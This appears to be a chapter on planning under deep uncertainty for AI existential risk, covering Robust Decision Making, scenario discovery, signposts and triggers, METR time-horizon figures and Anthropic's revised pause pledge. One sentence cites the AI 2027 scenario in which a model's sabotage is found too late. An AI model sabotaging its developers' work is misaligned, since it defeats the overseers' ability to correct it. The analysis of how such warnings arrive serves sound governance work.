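Futures missing from the list of scenarios could change which strategy ranks higher. Let *u* be the probability that none of the listed scenarios occurs, and let *d* be one strategy's lead over another in expected value if one of the scenarios does occur. The listed scenarios contribute *d*(1 − *u*) to the overall lead, but in the unlisted futures the strategy could do worse by as much as 1, which would reduce the lead by *u*. The strategy is therefore certain to stay ahead only if *u* is less than *d* ÷ (1 + *d*). With equal weights, defences lead the mix by 0.01, so a 1% chance of an unlisted future is enough to put the ranking in doubt. If the officials were confident that *q* was only 10%, the lead would be about 0.09 and the limit about 8%. These are worst cases, and most surprises would probably affect the strategies more evenly, but a narrow lead is still not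 a good reason to prefer a strategy.

Perhaps strategies that work in many known futures are also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but are not sure they would endorse it. The argument is plausible when the unknown future resembles the known ones, as it would if the technology developed at some intermediate speed. It is much weaker when the danger has a different cause, as with the dictator.

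### Cluelessness

Some philosophers go further and say that we are "clueless" if we cannot tell which of our actions would have better consequences overall, once we count effects into the distant future. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that ordinary expected value is unsuitable for comparing strategies by their total effects, because there are many relevant futures we cannot conceive of.

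DiGiovanni (2026) breaks the argument in *Cluelessness* into three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason. Third, our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions. Together, these premises imply that concern for everyone's welfare across all time and space never justifies preferring one action to another.

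One objection is that the unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, since we don't know which are larger. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing which are larger doesn't imply that they are exactly equal, and that learning of a single new possibility would upset any balance we had assumed. Another objection is that our best guesses are probably slightly better than chance. He answers that forecasters' successes over short periods are weak evidence that we can predict effects on this scale, and that researchers who try to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions.

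The philosopher and AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people face unawareness in everyday decisions too, without being clueless. DiGiovanni agrees, but says cluelessness begins when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. This test is sensible, but it doesn't show that every comparison fails. Someone could accept it and still think that the case for preventing a nuclear war next year passes.

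DiGiovanni points out that other values can still guide action even if the argument holds. A government that wants its living citizens to survive can compare a halt with a programme of defences without knowing how their survival would affect other galaxies. But many people give existential risk special priority because a catastrophe would destroy a vast future, and if DiGiovanni is right, that reason cannot favour one strategy over another.

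### Reserves and reversible choices

Governments can prepare for surprises by keeping money and skilled people in reserve. Suppose a reserve reduces the mix's chance of success by 0.03 in every listed scenario, because the governments spend less on each, but raises it by 0.30 in an unlisted one. If *u* is the probability of an unlisted scenario, the reserve is worth having when 0.30*u* exceeds 0.03(1 − *u*), which requires *u* to be above about 9%. The officials cannot measure *u*, but they can ask how often earlier planners were surprised by something not on their list.

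The gain of 0.30 assumes that someone notices the new danger in time, that money can still help, and that whoever controls the reserve spends it well. A reserve would help if relations between governments worsened slowly, but not if a catastrophe took a week and gave no warning. Holding money back may also mean missing an early chance to act that will not come again.

Reversible actions have similar advantages. Rosenhead and his colleagues measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run plans that it leaves open. If the officials can think of ten acceptable plans and a first step leaves eight possible, its robustness is 0.8. This measure rewards flexibility directly, but it also covers only the plans that somebody thought of. A treaty that expires after ten years unless governments renew it would usually keep more plans open than a permanent one. It would still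 leave time to learn and adapt, and it would also give every government a chance to leave.

Neither measure refutes DiGiovanni's argument. Saving resources until the situation is clearer is also an action with unknown long-run effects, and the people who inherit the reserve might use it to do harm. The case is easier to make for governments with the more limited aim of keeping their populations alive, because their successors will have at least a short warning of most of the surprises they need to survive.

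## Testing strategies by simulation: Robust Decision Making

The officials choosing between a halt, a programme of defences and a mix had only three scenarios, and they took the chances of success in each as given. With a computer model, they could calculate those chances from assumptions about inspectors, engineers and rival governments, and repeat the calculation for thousands of sets of assumptions.

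Robust Decision Making uses exploratory modelling, in which analysts run a model with many combinations of inputs to learn which ones make a strategy fail. They don't claim to know the right inputs, so they don't rely on a single forecast from the best available estimates.

As a simple example, suppose one group of developers defies the halt and works in secret. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors discover the project in a given year if they haven't already, and *T* the number of years the project takes. If *d* is the same every year, the project finishes undetected with probability (1 − *d*)ᵀ. Suppose the officials count the halt as a failure if this probability is above 25%. The halt then fails if *d* is below 50% for a two-year project, about 24% for a five-year project, or about 13% for a ten-year project.

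The officials can draw this boundary without knowing *d* or *T*. They can then ask their intelligence agencies whether inspectors could catch a quarter of secret projects each year, which is a narrower question than whether the halt will succeed. Most useful models have dozens of inputs, so analysts can't find the boundary with a short formula and have to search for it by running the model many times.

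### The steps of an analysis

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is built around exploratory modelling. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running the usual analysis "backward". People start with a plan, often one they already have, and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas in the usual analysis they agree on a forecast and then look for the best plan for it. RDM therefore lets people work together even if they disagree about the forecast.

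They begin by framing the problem in four parts, which the table illustrates for the halt:

| Part | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties | What the decision-makers cannot control | How long a secret project takes; whether safeguards work |
| Options | What they can do | Pay for inspectors, for defences or for both |
| Relationships | How actions and uncertainties produce results | The formula for finishing undetected |
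| Measures of success | How the parties judge the results | Chance of avoiding catastrophe; cost; loss of privacy |

The parties don't have to combine their measures into one score. An official who cares about privacy and one who cares only about survival can each judge the same simulation runs by their own measure.

Next, analysts run each strategy through many futures. There are usually too many combinations to run them all, so they run a sample that covers the full range of each uncertainty. They include unlikely values to find the conditions under which a strategy fails.

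The analysts then look for the conditions the failures share, and show the decision-makers what they would have to give up to avoid those failures. The decision-makers may accept the remaining weaknesses or revise the strategy. If they revise it, the analysts simulate it again, because a change that fixes one failure can cause another. For example, rewarding informers who report secret projects would raise the chance of detection, but false reports might lead an innocent government to leave the treaty.

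### Scenario discovery

Suppose the officials build a fuller model and test the halt in 1,000 simulated futures, and it fails in 200. Analysts can then use a method called scenario discovery, in which a computer helps them find a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. Here the description might be "inspectors discover fewer than 15% of secret projects a year, and a project takes less than six years". This is more useful to a minister than a list of 200 failures with dozens of numbers attached to each, which would be no help.

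Suppose 180 of the 1,000 runs meet both conditions, and the halt fails in 150 of those. The description's coverage is the share of all failures that it includes, 150 ÷ 200, or 75%. Its density is the share of its included runs that are failures, 150 ÷ 180, or 83%. A description that included every run would have a density of only 20%, or 200 ÷ 1,000.

Analysts can usually raise one of these figures by accepting a lower value for the other:

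| Description | Runs included | Failures included | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Wider | 380 | 190 | 95% | 50% |
| Narrower | 60 | 60 | 30% | 100% |

With the wider description, the officials would miss few failures, but half the futures they worried about would turn out fine. If they prepared an emergency programme for all of those futures, they would waste a lot of money. With the narrower description, every warning would be correct, but they would miss 140 failures. The wider description seems better when precautions are cheap and failure is irreversible.

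A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the runs and trims a thin slice from one end of one uncertainty's range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the density. It repeats this many times, and the analyst picks a stopping point. The resulting upper and lower limits form a rectangle on a graph of two uncertainties. The failures in the small model lie under a curve, because inspectors can make up for a short project with better detection, so any rectangle will leave out some failures or include some successes.

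Analysts could improve the fit by using several rectangles or adding more conditions, but this would make the description harder to understand. In the extreme case, they could list all 200 failures, which would give perfect coverage and density without helping anyone understand the failures.

Density, like any count of scenarios, depends on which futures the analysts included, so it does not measure the real-world probability of failure. The boundary between success and failure is usually a more useful finding than the number of failures, because it depends only on the model's equations.

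### Water and terrorism

RAND's analysts applied scenario discovery to a 2005 plan by the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California. The agency had not considered climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in six uncertain factors, and counted it as a failure if costs, including the cost of shortages, were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

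The failures mostly occurred when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the rain reaching the groundwater dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. When the analysts kept the plan's first steps but added a review every five years, failures fell to about 30. The agency also chose to add more recycling and storage, which reduced failures to 25.

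In 2007, while the US Congress debated renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, RAND analysts ran a model with 17 uncertainties. Two of them largely determined whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money: the chance of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would cover. Two government agencies had concluded that the guarantee would be a net cost, but they had assumed that Congress would give uninsured owners nothing. Assuming almost any other level of compensation would have reversed their conclusion. The analysts could show this without predicting what Congress would do.

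### The hundred-year study

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) carried out the main long-term application of RDM in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. To show that the method could work over a century, they used it to study how the world could keep getting richer without ruining its environment.

They adapted Wonderland, a simple published model of the economy, population and environment, and divided its world into a rich North and a poorer South. In the model, economic growth adds pollution, while innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of output, which they call decoupling. If pollution passes a threshold, it damages the environment's ability to support people. Nobody knows where the threshold is until pollution crosses it. Future decision-makers then respond according to their own values and abilities, which are also uncertain. The model has 43 uncertain inputs.

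Lempert and his co-authors used four measures of success. Two counted only income and length of life, one for the North and one for the whole world. The other two also counted the environment. Each measure gives an average yearly rate of improvement. On the worldwide measure that leaves out the environment, the twentieth century scores about 2.1%, and the 1930s and 1940s score less than 1%. They judged a strategy by its regret, and called a regret of more than two percentage points "overwhelming".

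They first tried 16 fixed strategies, which speed up decoupling by zero to four percentage points a year in each region. All 16 had overwhelming regret on at least one measure in a wide range of futures. The modest strategies did too little when the danger was serious, and the drastic ones cost too much when the problem would have largely gone away without them.

Slight Speed-Up, one of the cautious strategies, had little or no regret in nearly all of the 121 futures on the first map, which used a measure for the North that left out the environment. But on the measure that counted the environment and the whole world, it failed wherever economic growth was much faster than decoupling.

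Slight Speed-Up also did well on all four measures in three scenarios based on the work of the Global Scenarios Group, which studies sustainable development. A planner who tested it only in those three scenarios could reasonably have adopted it, but small changes to the assumptions behind the group's "Barbarization" scenario made it fail badly. This is probably the study's best evidence for testing strategies in many futures instead of a few.

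**Adaptive strategies.** They next tried strategies that set a pollution target for 2010 and adjust policy each year to meet it. The strictest of these, No Increase, did well on the first maps. A computer then searched for the strategy's worst case. It started from 500 random futures and changed the inputs step by step to make the strategy do worse. In the worst future it found, decoupling in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and meeting the target destroyed the region's economy. No Increase scored −7% a year, compared with 6% for the best alternative.

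To prevent this, they designed Safety Valve, which has the same target but relaxes it if the cost exceeds 1% of a region's output. They tested it in 2,278 futures, and its regret was above two points in only 51. In its worst case, where pollution grows unchecked and repeated epidemics devastate the South, Safety Valve scores −10%. Even the best alternative scores −2% in that future, so no strategy available in the model could have produced a good outcome.

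### How likely would failure have to be?

Lempert and colleagues asked how likely the 51 failing futures would have to be for a different strategy to become the better choice, without assigning those futures a probability themselves. They compared Safety Valve with the strategy that did best on average in the 51 futures. That strategy enforces looser targets whatever the cost. It is better than Safety Valve only if each failing future is nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures.

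If each of the 51 failing futures has a weight of 10 and each of the other 2,227 has a weight of 1, the failing futures have about 19% of the total weight (510 ÷ 2,737). As in the officials' break-even analysis, someone who puts the chance of such a future at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% could both choose Safety Valve.

The 19% break-even point depends on how bad we assume a collapse would be. The study measures collapse as a low average rate of improvement and gives less weight to later years, which is a poor way to represent extinction. If the losses in the failing futures counted ten times as much, the break-even point would fall to about 2%. That is roughly the share of failures in the sample, so someone who treated all 2,278 futures as equally likely would find the two strategies almost tied. Planners concerned with existential risk therefore shouldn't choose Safety Valve on the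 basis of this study without first changing how it scores catastrophe.

Lempert and his co-authors note that Safety Valve sometimes allows an environmental catastrophe that another strategy would have prevented. In a separate sample of 5,000 futures, No Increase did worse than Safety Valve in most cases but had the lowest maximum regret of any strategy. The targeted searches had found the opposite, a maximum regret of 13 points for No Increase and 8 for Safety Valve. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the searches excluded futures with implausible populations and the sample apparently did not. Even thousands of runs may miss the worst case, so analysts who care most about it should search for it directly.

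### Surprises and limits

The team also asked RAND experts to think of surprises that could defeat Safety Valve. They suggested a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in a virtual world and care about nothing that people value today. The analysts added these to the model, and Safety Valve still did well in most futures. The technological breakthrough reduced the break-even odds from nearly ten to about five. With 61 failures among 2,264 futures, odds of five give the failures a total probability of about 12%.

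This test was not very demanding. The analysts represented the epidemic, for example, by doubling death rates for 20 years, which would be a disaster but would not threaten extinction. They acknowledge that the experts could probably have defeated the strategy given more time, or if the analysts had been willing to make larger changes to the model.

The study makes no policy recommendations. Its model leaves out education, public health programmes and research funding, any of which might have helped in Safety Valve's worst case. RAND staff stood in for the governments, companies and citizens who would have to live with the decision. The study shows that people can use RDM to improve a strategy for a hundred-year period, but offers little evidence about which strategy the world should have followed.

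### Proposals for AI governance

A few people have proposed using these methods for AI governance, including for existential risk from AI. They suggest agent-based models, in which each company, government or other actor follows its own rules, to see whether their interactions lead to a race, an agreement or an accident. An algorithm would look for policies that do well on several measures in the most dangerous futures, and analysts would then test those policies in thousands of other futures.

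Simulation is useful because the uncertainties interact in ways that are hard to work out by hand. Suppose China could blockade Taiwan's chip exports, block the imports Taiwan's factories need, or invade. The factories could be destroyed, defended, captured intact, or shut down because the staff stay at home. That gives 12 combinations before anyone considers how many chips the United States has stockpiled or what European governments will do.

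There seems to be no completed study of this kind. One proposal sets out the steps for a model of existential risk but describes them as rough and preliminary. Another, published in 2026, reports no known use of exploratory modelling for AI governance. The causal diagram by Clarke and colleagues could be a starting point because it links many of the relevant uncertainties, but modellers would have to turn it into a simulation of how events unfold and how people respond.

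Running one model thousands of times would prepare a research group for surprising combinations of known events, but not for an event that the model leaves out. The runs may all be versions of the same story, varying in details such as the speed of the race or the size of the lead. The 2026 proposal therefore overstates the benefit when it suggests that groups could prepare for tens of thousands of scenarios instead of a handful.

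The same proposal acknowledges another disadvantage of sharing a model. Research groups that plan independently make different mistakes, so when one is caught unprepared, another may be ready. If they all test their plans with the same model, they could all miss the same danger. AI companies could also use a public model to predict what the groups will do. Time is a more ordinary obstacle, since a detailed agent-based model can take weeks of computing to explore, and decision-makers may not have the patience to study the results.

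A sensible first study would be much narrower than AI governance as a whole. For example, researchers could model the inspection of computing centres, where they can estimate electricity use, chip production and the number of inspectors from existing evidence. They might learn under what conditions an inspection treaty would fail, though not whether humanity will survive advanced AI.

### If the model is wrong

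No validated model of existential catastrophe exists, and nobody can check a model of human extinction against past cases the way meteorologists check their models against the weather. Critics can therefore object that changing the inputs of a wrong model only produces thousands of wrong answers. Worse, a planner who sees a strategy succeed in every simulation may feel safer than before.

For example, the hundred-year study considered using International Futures, a respected and much more detailed model, but that model assumed that markets would work well throughout the century. No choice of inputs could make it produce the breakdown of markets and institutions in the Barbarization scenario, so nobody could use it to test whether a policy would prevent that breakdown.

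The small model of the halt has a similar fault. If inspectors have a 40% chance of finding a five-year project each year, the project finishes undetected only about 8% of the time, and the halt appears safe. But the model allows for only one secret project. If there were ten, each with the same independent chance of being found, at least one would finish undetected about 55% of the time. Running the original model more times would not reveal this risk.

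Even a model that fits the past leaves the future uncertain. In their study of carbon taxes and subsidies, Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but whose emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Analysts therefore have to explore many futures even when they have good data. Robalino and Lempert could at least use the data to rule out many other futures. Researchers on existential risk often have no such data, so they have less reason to think that their range of futures includes the real one.

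Lempert and colleagues recommend using several models, or one model with alternative equations. They suggest asking, for example, whether a policy would still work if the economy behaved as Milton Friedman claimed instead of as Paul Krugman claims. This can expose a strategy that depends on one school's theory, but not one that depends on a mistake both schools make. Economists have also spent decades turning their theories into equations, whereas most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe exist only in words. A modeller would have to invent many of the equations, and if the same few people wrote all the models, agreement between the models would prove little.

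The study also suggests two signs that a model has failed. The first is that it cannot produce a plausible future that someone in the debate has proposed. The second is that a strategy that seemed robust in the model fails in the real world for a reason the analysts didn't anticipate. With existential risk, the second sign would come too late. The first is worth checking for before anyone relies on the results, by asking critics to describe the catastrophe they fear and seeing whether the model can produce it. If a critic of the halt had asked for a future with ten secret projects, the officials would have found that they needed a different formula.

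The most convincing reply is to use the results to decide what to investigate. If the halt fails in the model when inspectors find fewer than 15% of secret projects a year, the officials can investigate what share inspectors really find. They can see that this matters without trusting the rest of the model. If the halt succeeds in every run, they have nothing so specific to investigate, because the strategy may be good or the model may leave out a danger. Simulation is therefore much better for finding weaknesses in a strategy than for certifying that it is safe.

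Even then, a wrong model can raise false alarms. Safety Valve's worst case requires future leaders in the South who place no value on human health. The study calls this future "perverse" and says that participants in a real exercise might reject it, but warns that perverse futures do occasionally happen. Analysts who discard a failure because it seems too strange should therefore record their reasons, as they would when ruling out a combination of parameters.

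## Building in changes of course: signposts, triggers and pathways

Officials who adopted the halt on a dangerous technology would know from their simulations that it fails if inspectors find fewer than 15% of secret projects a year. They could estimate the real share by having engineers hide mock projects, and agree in advance to start an emergency programme if it drops to 20%. The share is a signpost, an indicator that planners watch, and 20% is the trigger, the value at which they take an action they have already prepared. The trigger is above 15% because the emergency programme takes time to start.

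### Assumption-based planning

One way to find signposts is to ask what would make the current plan wrong. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army, which had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends. After the Soviet empire collapsed, trends were a poor guide even to the next few years. In the new method, planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan and look for those that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it false. Dewar's later book of the same title calls these "load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions".

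Planners then choose signposts that would show an assumption starting to fail. They also look for shaping actions, which make the failure less likely (or more likely, if it would be welcome), and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for it. The foundation could do this for its inspectorate:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is at least 15 years away | Orders for the specialised equipment | Fund an agreement between the two laboratories' owners | Pay for designs of emergency measures |
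| Governments will admit inspectors | Refusals during trial inspections | Offer technical help to governments that accept | Develop ways to detect projects from outside |
| Inspectors can recognise a dangerous project | Results of tests with mock projects | Train inspectors alongside engineers | Protect informers |

Hedging takes the most imagination, because planners have to treat the possible failure of an assumption as certain and plan again from there. Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has failed. This scenario is built around a weak point in the plan, so planners can skip futures that would not affect the plan.

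The method depends on people noticing their assumptions, and organisations rarely write all of them down. For example, the officials' first model of the halt assumed a single secret project, but nobody had listed that assumption. The method also works better on mature plans than on tentative ones, because planners reveal more of their assumptions once they have had to make hard choices about resources.

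### Planning a sequence of actions

Assumption-based planning strengthens one plan, while *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to plan a sequence of actions, some of which may never be needed. Planners set a long-term aim, commit to short-term actions, and establish a framework for choosing later ones. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) explains that each action may eventually reach an "adaptation tipping point", where it no longer meets the aim. Planners draw the possible sequences as lines on a diagram like a metro map, and decide which signals would prompt them to change lines.

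Suppose a sea wall can withstand a rise of 50 cm and a replacement takes 15 years to build. The wall will last 100 years if the sea rises by 5 mm a year, but only 50 if it rises by 10 mm. Engineers who disagree about the rate can still agree on the 50 cm limit. To find the trigger for starting construction, they subtract the rise they expect during those 15 years from 50 cm, which gives 42.5 cm at the slower rate and 35 cm at the faster one. If they are unsure of the rate, they can use 35 cm and accept that they may build early.

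An action can also close off later ones. *Adapt or Perish*, a review of planning approaches, gives the example of dams and dikes that encourage towns to grow and so influence future policy options. Similarly, if the officials choosing between a halt and defences start with defences and let the technology spread, companies and voters may come to depend on it, and a halt that was possible in the first year may be politically impossible by the tenth. A map that shows the halt as available throughout would mislead them.

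### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defences show how such a plan works over a century. The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London, which the Environment Agency closes when a storm tide would otherwise flood areas upstream. According to the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the barrier will probably stop giving the required protection in about 2070. Before then, rising seas will force the agency to close it more often, and if it closes too often, staff cannot maintain it properly and it becomes less reliable. The agency therefore wants to raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm by 2050, so that it can let higher tides through.

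The agency has seven options for the longer term, including upgrading the barrier, building a new one at either of two sites downstream, and creating areas to store flood water. Four of them have very similar costs and benefits, so it has little reason to choose yet. It must choose by 2040 if the option is to be working by 2070. Until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, although it will use only some of that land. If somebody built houses on one of the sites first, the agency could lose that option.

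According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff check indicators such as the condition of the defences every five years and update the plan every ten. If the projections of sea level change, the deadlines move but the required heights of the walls stay the same. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what the first full review changed:

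| Item | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to choose the long-term option | 2050 | 2040 |
| Deadline to upgrade upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Deadline to upgrade downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Planning time for downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The agency brought the choice of option forward to allow enough time for planning and approval. Under the old estimate of planning time, planners could have started on the downstream defences in 2035, but under the new, longer estimate they need to start between 2025 and 2030. A plan can therefore go wrong because people misjudge how long they take to respond, even if they predict sea level correctly.

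These dates may already be outdated. Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than anticipated. IET, the engineering institution, gave the expected cost as at least £20 billion. If a replacement still takes 30 years from decision to operation, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030. The next ten-yearly update, in about 2033, would be too late, but the agency also plans to reassess its options by 2030.

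Planners concerned with AI lack three advantages that the agency has: an indicator that is hard to dispute, a danger that grows over decades, and responsibility for acting on what it finds.

### Acting too early or too late on AI

Sarma and colleagues discuss this problem in their RAND report on forecasting AGI, which language models largely drafted. They first consider the argument that governments should prepare for early arrival because it is worse to be late than early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for experts and testing facilities that are useful anyway.

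Let *E* be the loss from acting too early, *L* the loss from acting too late, and *p* the probability that the danger arrives before a later response would be ready. Acting now has the lower expected loss if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*E*, that is, if *p* > *E* ÷ (*E* + *L*). This threshold is about 5% if the loss from acting too late is 20 times the loss from acting too early, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times as large.

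Sarma and colleagues object that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution. The harms of acting early are also easy to miss. Regulation can favour large companies over new ones, obstruct defensive uses of AI, and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. If it concentrated power in a few companies, it might increase existential risk, and then *E* would not be small compared with *L*.

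Their answer is to begin with measures that help whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on the date. Strict safety requirements in the near term assume early arrival, for example, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes that arrival is further away. For three areas of policy, they suggest different timing:

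| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, before its release | A system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Research, talent and computing infrastructure | Continuously | These take years to develop, and stopping and restarting is costly |
| Help for workers | When job losses or changes in wages appear | Governments can measure the effects, but must set up the schemes in advance |

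The advice on research suits a government that wants to stay ahead in AI, which is one of the aims Sarma and colleagues assume. It is not robust for a planner mainly concerned with existential risk, because public money for AI research and computing could make the danger arrive sooner. Such a planner would want to treat safety research and general AI research as separate policies.

### Triggers for AGI and the evidence in 2026

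Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for reconsidering any plan that assumes advanced AI will arrive late. The first is a demonstration that AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, and the second is AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

The closest measurements of project length are the time horizons that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates at a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If a multiweek project means two working weeks, or 80 hours, the time horizon has to grow fivefold. At one doubling every four months, that would take about nine months from the March 2026 evaluation, so AI would reach the trigger around the end of 2026, or sooner if the true figure was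 above 16 hours.

But a system that fails half the time may not count as able to do the work. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey used an 80% success rate, and by that standard the best result in spring 2026 was 3.1 hours. At the same rate of growth, AI would not reach 80 hours until about the end of 2027. Two officials using the same trigger could therefore differ by a year on when AI had reached it.

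The other trigger is even less clear. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (June 2026) said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. But in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" only 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. AI has passed the 50% mark if writing code counts as research, but is only about halfway there if the AI has to lead the work. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Sarma and colleagues want companies to adopt standard measures of automation, but expect each company to be reluctant to publish its figures alone.

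They also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, without any dramatic change in policy. People argue about what each result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

This history can also support the opposite conclusion. Governments may have done little because nobody had committed them to act. A compromise is to make the review automatic and leave the response open. For example, once AI reaches the trigger, officials might have 60 days to choose a response. If they don't, a modest measure would take effect by default.

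### The lead-time problem

Suppose an institution needs 18 months to pass a law, hire staff and write rules. If the time horizon (the length of tasks AI can complete) doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold (2^4.5) in that time. If the institution starts when AI can do 80-hour projects, its rules will take effect when AI can do projects of about 1,800 hours, or 45 weeks of full-time work.

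Because the growth here is exponential, planners have to divide by the growth they expect during preparation, rather than subtract it as the sea-wall engineers could. To be ready at 80 hours, the institution must start at 80 ÷ 22.6, or about 3.5 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a value of 214 minutes, just over 3.5 hours, for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The time to start was therefore probably the second half of 2025.

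The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's January figures gave about seven months for the whole period since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated about four months:

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Start here to be ready at 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6-fold | 13.5 hours |
| 4 months | 23-fold | 3.5 hours |
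| 89 days | 71-fold | 1.1 hours |

No one knows whether growth will continue at any of these rates. The length of software tasks is also only a rough guide to danger, since a system could be dangerous without being good at long projects, or good at them and harmless.

Shortening the response helps a great deal. If the institution drafted the law and recruited the staff in advance, it might need only six months after the trigger. The time horizon would grow 2.8-fold in those six months, so the institution could wait until AI reached about 28 hours, when it would have much better evidence than at 3.5 hours. The Environment Agency secures land for barriers it may never build for the same reason. Governments can likewise prepare for crises in general before they know which one is coming.

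Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the measures they recommend will not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right. They therefore advise starting at once with whatever can be done quickly.

### Indicators that stop working

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. An 80-hour trigger is therefore beyond the range that the best-known test can reliably measure. Officials who rely on it might see the figures level off and conclude that AI had stopped improving, when in fact the test lacked hard enough tasks.

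AI tests often saturate like this. Sarma and colleagues report that on MMLU, a 2020 test of expert knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and many later systems have clustered within a few points of one another. Their report, written in early 2026, also lists FrontierMath, a mathematics test, among those on which AI remained well below experts. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and that Epoch AI, which publishes the test, had declared that tier saturated.

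Tests can also give false alarms. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. If a trigger brings unwelcome rules, a company also has a reason to keep its measured results just below the trigger. Dewar and colleagues had a similar worry about military rivals, and wanted signposts that nobody could fake.

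Several signposts are usually better than one. Suppose three independent indicators each detect a real danger 80% of the time and give a false alarm 10% of the time. If officials act when any one of them reaches its trigger, they will miss fewer than 1% of real dangers but have a 27% chance of a false alarm. If they wait for two out of three, they will detect about 90% of real dangers, with a 3% chance of a false alarm. One indicator should be enough to call a review meeting, but officials may want two before ordering a halt. The benefit mostly disappears if the indicators rely on the same test or the same company's data.

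### Signals that come too late

An accurate signal may arrive too late to act on. In *AI 2027*, the company's staff find evidence of sabotage only after China has stolen an earlier model, when slowing down would have serious drawbacks. If a company lets anyone download a model and researchers then discover that it can help design a pathogen, nobody can recall the copies. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to test systems before release. Even that may be too late for some abilities, because someone could steal the model before testing ends. In those cases, the trigger has to be an earlier sign, such as a weaker system doing part of the task, and companies need good security before they train the stronger system.

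Planners can check whether a signpost would give enough warning by working backwards. They identify the last point at which the response would still work, subtract the time the response takes, and ask what anyone could observe by then. If there would be nothing to observe, they need a different signpost or a response that doesn't wait for one.

### Commitments that do not last

Even if the signal is clear and early, the people who promised to act may change their minds. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and said it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change as a way to avoid slowing development.

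The case for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If its rivals continue, they will build similar systems at about the same time and may take less care, and the company that paused will have less influence over what happens next. On this view, the old pledge was a mistake, and Anthropic was right to correct it before it mattered.

Transformer, a publication about AI, gave the opposing view in its headline, *The end of voluntary pauses*. The main objection is that a promise to pause is only useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and those reasons are strongest when rivals are close. Rivals usually are close, and the AI Futures Project estimated that in 2025 the leading American company was no more than two months ahead of its nearest rivals. If two months does not count as a significant lead, the new condition would rarely be met. Other organisations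 may also have relied on the old pledge in their plans, and they now have reason to doubt any similar promise.

Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for one company acting alone, but if every company follows it, none will pause, even if all would prefer a general pause to a race. The pledge could have helped start such a pause only if other companies had expected Anthropic to keep it.

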